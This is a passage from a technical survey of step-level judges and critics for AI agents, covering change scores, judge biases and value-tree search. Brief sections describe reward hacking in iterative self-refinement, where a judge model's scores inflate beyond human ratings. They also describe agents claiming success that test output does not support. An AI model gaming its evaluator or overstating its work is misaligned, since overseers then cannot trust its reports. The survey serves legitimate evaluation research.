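The method stopped working when steps were short. Qwen3-14B averaged between 64.1 and 64.6% with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but only 54.7 and 54.4% with steps of 256 and 512 tokens, about the same as a single attempt. Xiong and colleagues note that shorter steps mean more decisions and more resampling. A plausible reason for the drop is that a paragraph seldom changes the odds enough for the gate to detect. The cap of twelve rejections is unlikely to be the cause, since a run with 512-token steps should need only about seven at the intended rate. So the results support judging a page or more of reasoning at a time, but not every sentence.

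Training the gate also took a lot of computation, about 200 hours per model on a server with H200 graphics processors. A developer who replaces the model may have to train a new gate.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

Self-Step Rejection takes a verdict directly from the model's output probabilities. In *STEPWISER*, the judge writes an analysis of the step before giving its verdict. Training rewards the judge when its verdict matches a label derived from rollouts.

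The researchers compared several ways of producing those labels. The simplest calls a step good if at least one of 16 rollouts from it succeeds. They point out that this treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The ratio rule described earlier compares the rates before and after a step, but they settled on thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. Since 55% divided by 60% is 0.92, both steps still count as good. The rule therefore filters out steps that did serious damage, but it doesn't distinguish steps that helped from those that did slight harm. A third rule, based on the work of Setlur and colleagues, adds a multiple of the change in success rate to the success rate itself.

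The judge's instructions are to look for explicit errors in the new step, with no mention of progress. The main test, ProcessBench, also measures error detection, by checking whether a judge can find the first step that human annotators marked as wrong. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored 53.8 when trained on the simplest labels, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the third rule. With 1.5 billion parameters, the three rules gave almost the same result, between 34.8 and 36.2. Labels that take account of change can therefore make a capable judge better at finding mistakes, but ProcessBench doesn't measure whether they also make it better at measuring change.

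Writing out an analysis raised the larger judge's score under the ratio rule from 47.9 to 60.5, but raised the smaller judge's by only two points. Taking a majority vote over eight verdicts added just 1.3 to 2.2 points, which fits the earlier finding that repetition can't remove a judge's consistent errors.

The researchers also used the judge to guide a model as it worked, discarding rejected steps and allowing up to five attempts at each. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.4% to 63.3% with the ratio rule, and to 61.9% with the simplest labels. The model wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens, including the discarded steps but not the judge's analyses. The steps averaged about a hundred tokens, far shorter than the ones on which Self-Step Rejection failed. These gains don't necessarily conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues,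 because the problems were easier and the solutions had only about seven steps, so each step could affect the outcome more.

### Looking inside the model

All of these judges work from text. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, look for a measure of progress in the agent model itself. Developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version, called the reference model. In theory, once this training has found the best possible balance, every token's probability satisfies:

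p(trained) = p(reference) × exp(A / β)

Here A is the token's advantage and β is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives A = β × log(p(trained) / p(reference)), which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage. If the trained model gives a tool call a probability of 0.40 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the log ratio is +1.39. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −1.39. Calculating the log ratio requires access to both models' probabilities, but no rollouts, labels or judge prompt.

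This A differs from the change in value used so far. It assumes an ideally trained model and depends on what the developers rewarded, which may not match success on the task at hand. Its zero point also differs, because the log ratio can't be negative when averaged over the trained model's own choices, whereas true changes in value average to zero. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that a step helped, although the scores may still rank steps usefully.

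The formula also scores the agent's action before the result comes back. "Ida Venn born" is a sensible query, and the trained model might well give it a higher probability than the reference model does. The damage came from the page the search returned, which the progress advantage for that action can't reflect.

Oh and colleagues mostly tested the progress advantage on complete runs. They generated eight attempts at each task in four sets of agent tasks, such as online shopping and customer service, and used the progress advantage to choose one.

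| Model | Average attempt | Chosen by progress advantage | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 33.1% | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 62.1% | 67.5% |

The best process reward model in this comparison reached 33.6% and 54.9%, barely better than choosing at random. The process reward models were developed for other kinds of tasks, which may explain why they did so badly.

A prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more competitive. In predicting whether a customer-service run would succeed, it did worse than the progress advantage for three of four models on airline tasks but better for three of four on retail tasks. Its AUROC for those three models on retail tasks was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the progress advantage. The researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which favours their method, although they report that a single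 fixed choice still beat the other baselines.

Companies rarely release the exact reference model, so most of these experiments used a substitute. To see how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on two puzzle games and kept the exact reference. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable effect, they always picked a successful run out of 128 when they used the exact reference. With a substitute, they beat random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes go in an unintended direction, they fell far short of a perfect choice even with the exact reference.

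They tested single steps in one experiment, by looking for the decisive error in failed runs by teams of agents. On one of two sets of runs, the lowest-scoring step matched the human label about as often as the step chosen by a specially trained system, but the task remained hard for every method. None of these tests compared the progress advantage with measured changes in value, so we don't yet know how closely it tracks progress.

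*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a small network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each step was correct. On steps written by Qwen3-8B, the network's average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.604, compared with 0.565 for the best process reward model, which had about 7 billion parameters. The process reward model did slightly better on mathematics but worse on planning and general knowledge.

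This suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about its steps that a judge may struggle to get from the text. But Ni and colleagues trained their network to detect incorrect steps, and a step can be correct and still contribute nothing. A next experiment could train the same kind of network on the values that Du and colleagues measured. If it found the consequential steps in successful solutions, where judges reading the text mostly failed, the information those judges lacked would be in the model's internal activity rather than in its text.

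## What changes when the judge sees the work before and after?

A reasoning step usually produces only more text, but many of an agent's steps also change something outside the transcript, such as a file, a web page or the state of a proof. A judge can compare the work before and after such a step, which is better evidence of progress than a written account. But the judge also learns which version came later, and that alone can raise some judges' scores.

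### What each kind of record lets a judge check

| Record | What a judge can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | Which passages the author added, cut or reworded | Whether a new claim is true |
| A code diff (the lines added and removed) | Whether the edit is in the right place and does what the author intended | How the rest of the program behaves afterwards |
| Screenshots around a click | Whether the click had a visible effect, such as opening the right form | Anything off screen, such as whether the server saved the form |
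| A command with its output | Whether the command ran and what it returned | Whether the output matters to the task |
| The remaining goals of a formal proof | Exactly which statements still need a proof | Whether anyone can prove them |

The last row concerns proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs line by line and list the statements (goals) that remain to be proved after each step. The list is exact, but counting its entries can mislead a judge. Splitting one hard goal into three easy ones is progress, although the count rises. Replacing a goal with a stronger statement leaves the count unchanged, but if the stronger statement is false, the proof cannot be completed from there.

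The agent writes the drafts and the diff, while the environment produces the other three records. The difference matters because an agent also describes its own work. It might write "I fixed the login bug and all the tests pass," but the evidence for that is the test runner's output. A critic that sees only the agent's description, or only a plausible diff, has to guess the result. The overconfident reviewers in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues had to guess because they couldn't run tests.

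A critic still has to interpret evidence from the environment. If it checked only whether a search returned a page, it would approve the misleading page the lighthouse agent found.

### Scoring an action before its result exists

Some critics score a step after seeing its result, as Li and colleagues' critic does with search results. But an agent can't easily undo sending an email or deleting a file, so a developer may want a verdict before the agent acts. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that estimates the probability that a proposed action will advance the task. The critic sees what happened after other actions, but never the result of the one it is scoring.

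On a web task, the critic reads the current page, the proposed action, and the earlier steps with the pages that followed them. It also reads up to four records from finished tasks, two of productive actions and two of unproductive ones. Each record contains the situation, the action, what happened next, and the confidence the critic stated at the time. If the agent proposes pressing "Search" on a travel site with the date field empty, a record of a similar click that produced only an error message could help the critic recognize the problem.

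The labels in these records also come from a model. After each task, the labeller reads the whole run and marks every step as productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and each step gets the majority label. Its instructions count a step as productive if progress followed, and as unproductive if the agent had to retry or change its approach. The prompt for web tasks contains each action and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the resulting pages. The labeller has to infer from the agent's later actions whether a click worked, so the labels rest partly on the agent's own account.

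This did little harm in one of two tests. The table shows the average gap between the stated confidence of the critic, GPT-5.4, and the actual share of productive steps.

| Test | No records | Records with model-made labels | Records with rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 0.318 | 0.176 | 0.169 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.154 |

The model-made labels therefore delivered 95% of the possible improvement on the web tasks and 61% on the phone tasks.

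The records helped the critic much less in telling good actions from bad ones. On Mind2Web, AUROC rose only from 0.672 to 0.704, so most of the benefit came from correcting the critic's overall confidence. Zeng and colleagues also simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects the three least promising steps in each task. Using the critic's scores to choose those steps raised success from 2.1% to 23.7%. Choosing them with a measure based on token probabilities, which ranked steps worse than chance, still raised success to 20.7%, and a perfect choice would have raised it to 34.9%.

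The rules behind the other set of labels measure progress only roughly. On Mind2Web, a step is labeled productive only if it matches the action in a human's recording, so steps on a valid alternative route are marked as failures. On a live version of the same test, every step up to the last milestone the agent reaches is labeled productive, including any pointless detours before that milestone. The rule for command-line tasks comes closer to measuring a change in value, since a command generally has to raise the task's reward by more than 0.05 to be labeled productive.

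To test how much the results depended on these rules, Zeng and colleagues had a separate GPT-5.4 judge relabel the steps, with instructions to accept harmless exploration and alternative routes. Its labels matched those from the rules on 74 to 82% of steps across the web and phone tests, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Of GPT-5.4's own steps on Mind2Web, 19.4% were productive under the rules and 31.7% were productive according to the judge. Labels assigned at random at those rates would match 61% of the time, compared with the actual 74.5%. In most disagreements, the judge accepted a step that the rules rejected, as its instructions encouraged. But it also rejected about a third of the steps that matched the human's action, even though the prompt included that action.

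### When later passes for better

Robotics researchers have studied before-and-after judging closely because they record robots' attempts on video. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed 30 frames from a robot video to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the estimates tended to climb steadily whether the robot succeeded or failed, so the model could produce a believable progress curve from the order alone.

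To address this, they shuffled the frames but kept the first as a reference point, because many actions look just as plausible in reverse. They then measured the rank correlation between estimated progress and real time, which is 1 when the two orders match. In simulated tasks where about half of the attempts succeeded, treating a correlation below 0.5 as a failure classified 71% of attempts correctly. Without shuffling, successes and failures had almost the same range of correlations.

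General-purpose models still depended on frame order in 2026. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes a test that plays videos both forwards and backwards. Estimated progress should fall when a video is reversed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 98.42 out of 100 on forward videos, but no general-purpose model tested scored above 76.31 on reversed ones. A version of RoboBrain trained for the task scored about 87 in both directions on one dataset.

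Other tests use pairs of images. *EgoTSR++* (2026) presents two states of a task in both orders and checks whether the model picks the same one each time. *HELP* (2026) has the model judge whether neighbouring frames show improvement, stagnation or regression, and its examples include dropped objects and failed grasps. According to a survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), some developers now train judges on video segments with repeated or reversed frames, so that the correct progress score sometimes stays flat or falls.

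The survey also describes a way to stop slightly inflated scores from adding up to a total above 100%. A judge called Robo-Dopamine scores a gain as a share of the work left and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 40% to 70% complete scores +0.50, because it covers half of the remaining 60%. Falling from 70% to 35% scores −0.50. The total stays between 0 and 100% however many changes a program chains together this way.

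A critic reading a numbered transcript gets the same cue as a model watching a video in order. A developer can't remove that cue as easily by shuffling the text, because later paragraphs usually refer to earlier ones.

### Labels, length and anchors

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested whether a judge scores a revised answer differently when it can also see the original. Six models rated revised answers to open-ended questions both ways. Four gave slightly higher average scores when they saw the original, and two gave lower ones. The changes ranged from −0.29 to +0.17 points, on averages between about 5 and 8.5, and almost exactly cancelled out across the six models. These averages don't support a general rule that seeing the original raises scores, although the paper says the judge consistently scored refined answers higher.

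A label had a larger effect on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes to answers without changing the answers, and had the model score them out of 10.

| Note on the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.84 |
| Carefully revised and professionally refined | 6.61 |
| Raw AI output that no human has reviewed | 5.27 |

If the effects carry over to a before-and-after prompt, the judge would score a copy labelled "revised" 1.34 points higher than an identical copy labelled "raw". Human raters who compared answers with and without such notes found no difference in quality.

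Flattering labels affected stronger judges less. Five kinds of favourable cue raised the scores Llama gave by an average of 0.24 points, and those GPT-4.1 gave by 0.02. But unfavourable cues still lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points. With a capable judge, calling the earlier version a rough draft may therefore distort the comparison more than calling the later one polished.

Other labels also affect judges' verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950. Swapping the two dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% on a creative-writing test and Gemini's by 4%. Those dates are a much cruder cue than "draft 1" and "draft 2", but Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that even a filename changed the scores three frontier models gave to the same document. The direction and size of the change varied with the document and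 the label, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

Hiding labels is safer than correcting them later. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five small open models judged answers with false labels attached and were then shown the true labels. Under ordinary prompting, they changed about 75 to 85% of their verdicts. Some of those changes may have come from asking again, but the first verdicts clearly weren't firm judgements of the text.

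Later versions also tend to be longer. Llama's average score rose by 0.16 points when Xu and colleagues padded answers with a few filler phrases, and fell by 0.60 when they condensed the answers while keeping the content. A judge biased toward length could rate an answer lower after a useful edit that removes repetition.

A judge's score for the first version may also anchor its score for the second. If it gave the first draft 7 out of 10, it may be less likely to give the next one 3. There is little direct evidence for this, and earlier scores can be useful. Ma and colleagues gave their model its previous estimates to make the later ones consistent. Zeng and colleagues found that including the critic's old confidence in the retrieved records made its new estimates slightly more accurate. But those records also contained what happened next, which could correct a bad score, and a critic that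 sees only its last score lacks that information.

### Does the earlier version help at all?

A developer might prefer to leave out the earlier version because of these risks. Ma and colleagues found that scoring one frame at a time lowered the rank correlation from 0.74 to −0.08 on a set of robot videos. But this removed all the other frames, not just the earlier one, so it shows only that a single frame was too little context. Ye and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by adding only the original answer and its history, but they measured whether scores rose or fell, not whether they became more accurate.

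A better experiment would show one judge the same work after a step, with and without the work before it, and check both sets of verdicts against rollouts from before and after the step. Du and colleagues already have suitable rollouts for mathematics. For code, researchers could run the tests before and after each edit, although the tests may not detect a partial improvement.

### Four tests for a before-and-after judge

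Anyone with a few dozen pairs of versions can check a judge for the most obvious faults. Suppose the lighthouse agent writes two versions of its answer. The first names the architect, and the second adds the correct birthplace with a source. The critic returns a change score from −100 to +100.

| Test | What to do | What a sound judge should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | Put the same text in both places | 0 |
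| Swapped order | Present the second version as the first, and the first as the second | The same size of change with the opposite sign |
| Hidden labels | Call the versions A and B, and remove dates, filenames, round numbers and the agent's summary | The same preference, by about the same amount |
| Worsened "after" | Add a known fault to the second version, such as the painter's birthplace, but keep the agent's confident summary | A lower score than for the sound version, and a negative one if the fault outweighs the improvement |

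The correct first answer depends on the instructions. Li and colleagues use a critic that has to penalise a step that gains nothing, so −1 would be correct for that critic.

The swap also shows how large the bias is. Suppose the judge's score is the real difference d plus a bonus b for whichever version it believes came later:

original order: s₁ = d + b

swapped order: s₂ = −d + b

Adding the two equations gives b = (s₁ + s₂) / 2, and subtracting them gives d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2. If the judge scores a pair +30 in the original order and −10 after the swap, the bonus is 10 and the judge's real preference is 20. The same judge should give two identical versions about +10. It would also give +5 to an edit that did 5 points of damage, so an agent that keeps every edit with a positive score would keep that one. The calculation assumes the bonus is the same for every pair, and scoring identical versions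 helps to check this.

Some of the judge's answers will change at random. To separate these changes from bias, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice. If swapping the order changes which version the judge prefers in 18 of 100 pairs, and repeating the original prompt changes it in 6, the excess is 12 in 100. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 in 100. If the two rates are treated as independent, the interval with 100 pairs would run from about 3 to 21, so the judge would not be called biased. With 400 pairs and the same rates, it would run from about 8 to 16, and the judge would be called biased.

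Lukassen and colleagues found that the language-model judges of 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when two rival answers swapped places, but all eight typed decision models they tested did change theirs. These models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the language-model judges, which makes them tempting as critics that run after every step. The researchers didn't test revised versions, so a judge that passes their swap test could still favour a version because it came later.

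The fourth test matters most, because a judge that always answers 0 passes the other three. The faults should range from obvious to subtle, since a judge that notices a missing paragraph may still miss a changed digit. The swap works for drafts, reversible code edits and many screenshots. It makes little sense for a command and its output, because the output can't come first. In that case, a developer can replace the real output with an error message and check whether the score drops.

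### A fresh judge or one that knows the history?

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model scored each version and suggested changes. Human raters, who saw one version at a time, scored the same essays using the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another GPT-3.5 judge, which used the same rubric but did not see the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model's limited ability can't explain the inflation by itself.

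The length of the history can't fully explain the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings either. Pan and colleagues showed the author and the judge, two copies of the same model, either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when both copies saw one round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one copy had more history than when both saw one. The researchers suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. Each condition had only 23 essays, so the study may have missed a smaller gap. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

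*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes market research reports and revises them over several rounds. The reviewer could see its earlier reviews and the writer's replies. Its average scores started at about 7 out of 10 for clarity and 8 for layout, and reports reached 10 on both within four rounds. The researchers suspected that the reviewer might be scoring revisions higher just because they came later, so they had a model compare versions without knowing which round each came from. The model still preferred the later versions, and a brief human inspection supported this. But the first drafts were often too short, so a preference for longer reports could explain part of the model's verdict, and the researchers didn't collect human scores for each round. The result shows that rising scores can reflect real improvement, at least while the early drafts have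 obvious faults.

A judge that sees none of the earlier steps can also err, by mistaking a redundant step for progress. The lighthouse agent's redundant search returns a page that names the architect, and a judge that sees only this result would call it useful, not knowing that the agent already had the page. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, removing a warning about repeated actions raised the critic's average calibration error from 0.176 to 0.193.

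So the judge needs some of the history, but not the whole conversation. The checking model in Claude Code's /goal command reads the transcript, which mixes tool results with the agent's explanations. A safer arrangement would start a new call for each verdict and give the judge the task, the two unlabelled versions, and a list of earlier actions with their actual results. It would leave out earlier scores and the agent's claims about what it achieved. This is an inference from separate experiments. The arrangement would also lose some useful context, such as why the agent tried an unusual step. A developer can check whether it is still the better choice by running the four tests once with the full transcript and once with the shorter record.

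## How do agents use change scores to decide what to pursue?

An agent needs a rule to turn a critic's score into an action. The Budget-Aware Value Tree, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, is a good example to examine in detail because its rules are short and it needs no training. One model writes the searches and, under a second prompt, scores the change each search produced. A small program then applies the rules that turn those scores into actions.

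### From a score to an instruction

The program stores a value for every node in the search tree, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The question alone always starts at 0.1. After each search, the critic reads the full history and the previous value, then returns a whole number from −4 to +4. The program updates the value like this:

new value = parent's value + change / 10, kept between 0.1 and 1

If the agent continues from that node, the new value decides which instruction it gets.

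| New value | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| No higher than the parent's | Try a different query or line of reasoning, and don't answer yet |
| Higher than the parent's, but below 0.8 | Go one step deeper, or answer if the evidence is already sufficient |
| 0.8 or more | Answer now |

Here are the three searches from the lighthouse question, with a critic that judges them accurately.

| Point in the work | True value | Critic's change | Stored value | Next instruction |
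|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.30 | | 0.1 | |
| After the useful search | 0.60 | +3 | 0.4 | Go deeper |
| After the redundant search | 0.60 | −1 | 0.3 | Try something different |
| After the misleading search | 0.25 | −2 | 0.1 | Try something different |

The misleading search should score −3 or −4, but the critic has to keep the value in range, so it can't score the search below −2. Every question starts at 0.1 however easy it is, so the stored values aren't probabilities of success.

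These rules work well as long as the critic identifies the biography's subject as a painter. If it confuses her with the architect, it might give +3, because the page seems to supply the missing birthplace. The stored value would then rise to 0.6, and the agent, told to go deeper or answer, could answer "Molden" immediately. The critic never scores answers, and each answer inherits the value of the node it came from, so "Molden" would enter the final choice at 0.6.

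After finding its first answer, the program keeps searching until the budget runs out. It also starts averaging each node's value with those of its children, and at the end it returns the answer with the highest value. If it still has no answer when the tool calls run out or only a fifth of the tokens remain, it forces one from the best unfinished node.

### Which branch gets the next search

The program chooses where to search next by drawing a node at random, with probability proportional to V^(1/r). Here V is the node's stored value and r is the share of the budget left, measured in tool calls or tokens, whichever is scarcer. The table gives an example with two nodes.

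| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the node at 0.4 | Chance of choosing the node at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 25% | 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 10 | 2% | 98% |

The agent therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on its best branch later. Unfinished nodes stay in the pool, and since no value falls below 0.1, each keeps some chance of selection. The system selects weak branches less often but doesn't delete them, so it can recover from a bad score. Deleting a branch would make a scoring error permanent, and *PAC-CF* (2026) reports that some ranking errors persist even when the evaluator scores branches repeatedly. Agents that can abandon a branch may seldom do so. In *TreeSeeker* (2026), a search agent chose to prune in only 5% of its operations, while it continued an existing branch in 51% and opened a new one in 43%.

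If the lighthouse agent has used three of its five calls and still has plenty of tokens, 40% of its budget is left and the exponent is 2.5. The agent then has about a 65% chance of returning to the point just after the useful search, and a 2% chance of continuing from the painter's page. But if the critic mistook the painter for the architect and stored a score of 0.6 for the painter's page, the agent has about a 64% chance of continuing from there, so the rule concentrates the remaining budget as strongly on a mistake as on a good lead.

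Inflated scores make this rule's choices more random if every value rises by the same amount. With a quarter of the budget left, raising 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.7 increases the weaker node's chance of being chosen from 16% to 21%. Doubling every value would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the ratios matter.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the system on four sets of multi-hop questions, which require the agent to combine facts from several pages, as the lighthouse question does. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons at length before acting, and a version of Qwen3-30B that doesn't. The baseline ran independent attempts until it had used the same budget as the system, then took the most common answer. The scores are exact match, the share of answers that match the reference answer.

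| Model | Majority vote, 5 calls | Majority vote, 20 calls | Value tree, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.194 | 0.334 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.289 | 0.293 | 0.386 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the value tree did as well with 5 calls as voting did with 20. But voting is a weak baseline on such a small budget, because if a question needs two or three searches, 5 calls allow only one or two complete attempts to vote on. Voting with Qwen barely improved even with 20 calls, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model repeating the same failed attempt.

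They then added the parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-OSS-20B and 10 calls.

| System | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.268 |
| Search tree, next node chosen at random | 0.215 |
| Search tree with the critic's values | 0.309 |
| The same, with budget-dependent selection | 0.388 |

Tree search without a critic did worse than voting because it spread the calls over too many branches. The critic's values added 0.094, and budget-dependent selection added another 0.079, though that second gain ranged from 0.028 on one question set to 0.148 on another.

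*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reran the value tree under much tighter limits, from one call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. Any attempt that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, the value tree averaged 0.28, while BATS, a system that keeps the agent informed of its remaining budget, averaged 0.24. But the value tree led only on the two tightest budgets, where BATS scored below 0.05. On the two looser budgets, BATS led 0.43 to 0.33 and 0.47 to 0.41. The value tree's advantage therefore depends on the budget and the method it is compared with, and majority voting may have been an easy baseline to beat.

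### Did change scores cure the overconfidence?

Li and colleagues chose change scores because models overrate their own work, and they say this makes pruning reliable. Their experiments don't test this claim, because the ablation removes the critic entirely instead of replacing its change scores with absolute ones. The appendix doesn't include that comparison either.

The gain of 0.094 shows that this critic is better than random selection, but the form of its scores may not be the reason. The critic also triggers the instruction to try something different, which might help a stuck agent even if the program issued it at random. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, rejecting steps at random raised the same model's accuracy on mathematics by 3.6 points. The critic's prompt also tells it to be harsh and to avoid positive scores when the evidence is weak, which might lower absolute scores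 just as effectively.

The critic may not be judging change directly. Its prompt describes what each level of the absolute scale means, with 7 or 8 for work that has covered most of the essential facts. The critic could score the work 7, subtract the previous value of 4, and return +3. That change score would be based on an absolute score and would have the usual inflation.

A developer could check this by showing the critic the same history twice, with a previous value of 3 in one prompt and 5 in the other. A critic that judges only the latest step should give the same change score both times. One that picks an absolute score and subtracts the previous value should give a change score 2 points higher when the previous value is 3.

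The controller that Fang and colleagues built on top of the value tree chooses between searching, breaking the question into parts, and answering. For each option, it adds the critic's change score to signals about the question's structure, subtracts a penalty that grows as the budget shrinks, and divides by the resources the option would use. A few fixed rules then block obvious mistakes, such as answering too early. With a budget of two calls and 300 tokens, the controller reached an average exact match of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the value tree. Removing the penalty, the structural signals, the division by resource use or the fixed rules lowered this to between 0.32 and 0.35. No variant removed the change score or replaced it with an absolute one, which leaves the same gap as before.

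The best direct evidence for change scores still comes from Du and colleagues, whose judges did better with change scores than by subtracting one estimate from another, but fell far short of the noise ceiling. A fair test for search agents would keep the tree, the budget and the strict wording the same and change only the form of the critic's reply. It would then compare the stored values with rollouts. This should be practical because Li's agents searched a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so researchers could restart a run from any node.

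Part of the critic's job may not need a language model at all. Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues (2026), in *Not Worth Another Token*, compared a model judge with simple formulas for deciding which search results a report-writing agent should keep. One formula is:

score = λ × similarity to the question − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest result already kept

A program calculates the similarities from numerical representations of the text, and λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty. The formula would heavily penalise the lighthouse agent's redundant search, because the agent already has that page. It would probably keep the painter's page, which is new and closely related to the question. Catching that mix-up takes some understanding of the text.

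| Filter applied after each search | Tokens used per report | Quality score | Coverage of key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 375,000 | 57.8 | 70.2 |
| Similarity formula | 115,000 | 56.6 | 63.5 |
| Model judge | 212,000 | 59.7 | 49.7 |

The model judge produced the reports with the highest quality scores, but another model assigned those scores using a rubric. The judge did much worse than the formula on coverage, which compares each report with key points from source documents and penalises contradictions. Kolukuluru and colleagues point out that they had no baseline that simply searched less, so some of the savings may come from a smaller search rather than good choices about what to drop.

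### How small errors add up

An absolute score can be wrong, but the next one starts afresh. A running total of change scores keeps every earlier mistake. If each change score is too high by b on average, and also has an independent random error of typical size s, then after n steps:

error in the total ≈ n × b, plus or minus about s × √n

With a bias of only +0.05 per step, twelve useless steps raise a value from 0.2 to the answering threshold of 0.8. On the value tree's scale, a critic would have this bias if it alternated between 0 and +1 for steps that achieve nothing. An absolute judge that is always 0.4 too high is less accurate at first, but the two errors are equal after eight steps, and after that the running total of change scores is further off.

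The tests by Li and colleagues were too short to show much of this. With five calls, a bias of 0.05 can add at most 0.25 to any branch. The largest budget was only 20 calls, spread across a whole tree.

The critic's penalty for useless steps is also a safeguard, because it lowers the value of a branch when the critic detects such steps. But on long tasks the same penalty could lower the value of a good branch. The smallest change the critic can report is 0.1, twice the typical change in value over a run of a hundred steps. Twenty steps that each add 0.02 should raise a branch's value by 0.40. If the critic detected no meaningful gain in any of them, it would instead lower the value to the minimum.

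Robotics researchers face the same problem when they chain estimates of progress. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that the errors accumulate. Their judge scores each gain as a share of the remaining work, which keeps the total in range but only slows the accumulation. If the judge credits each useless step with 5% of the remaining work, the total takes 28 steps to rise from 0.2 to 0.8, compared with 12 if each step added a fixed 0.05.

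Their other, more effective remedy is to average three estimates at each point: the running total, a fresh estimate of progress since the start, and a fresh estimate of the distance from the goal. The average then becomes the base for the next step. If both fresh estimates correctly stay at 0.2, the same bias raises the average only to about 0.22, where it levels off. In an optional version, the system also updates its value less when the two fresh estimates disagree, since disagreement often means the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

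A robot's judge can look at a picture of the finished task, but the lighthouse agent's critic doesn't have the right answer to refer to. Every few steps, it could still compare the current evidence with the question alone and use that estimate to correct the running total. The estimate is an absolute score, so any inflation in absolute scores returns with it. A developer has to weigh that steady error against the growing error in an uncorrected total, and the case for regular fresh estimates is stronger for longer tasks.

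### What the convergence proof guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that, given a large enough budget, the value tree reaches an answer with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that some path exists on which every step raises the stored value by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the path needs K = 7 steps to go from 0.1 to the threshold of 0.8. Every node in the pool has at least some minimum chance p of selection, so with enough draws the program will eventually pick the right node seven times. To keep the chance of failure below ε, the number of steps M has to satisfy:

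M ≥ (K + √(2K × ln(1/ε)) + 2 × ln(1/ε)) / p

Suppose the pool never holds more than 20 nodes and the exponent stays at 1, the most favourable case. Then p is 0.1/20 = 0.005, and the bound for keeping the chance of failure below 5% is about 3,900 steps. If the exponent can rise to 4, as it does with a quarter of the budget left, the bound grows to about 3.9 million. These are worst-case figures, and the real system usually answers far sooner, but the proof does not show that it will answer in a run of 20 calls.

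The assumption about progress matters more than the size of the bound. It concerns the critic's scores, so it presupposes that the critic will recognise real progress on the right path, and it allows the critic to reward wrong paths too. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will reach an answer, but not that the answer will be correct. For example, a critic that gave +1 to every search, whatever it found, would satisfy the assumption and send the agent to an answer after seven steps.

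### Scoring the alternatives together

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. From a given state, the agent proposes up to five actions, and the program discards near-duplicates, such as two clicks on the same button. The agent tries each remaining action, and a model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and lists what changed. A judge then receives all the alternatives together, with these lists and the final screenshots, and scores each one from −1 (harmful) to 1 (task complete or nearly so).

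The judge must rely on visible evidence and ignore the agent's claims of success. It must also give similar candidates different scores unless they are indistinguishable. Buvanesh and colleagues similarly rate partial solutions together, but they group them at random, whereas the candidates here all start from the same state. For the lighthouse question, such a judge would receive the architect's biography alongside the painter's, which would make the mix-up much easier to notice.

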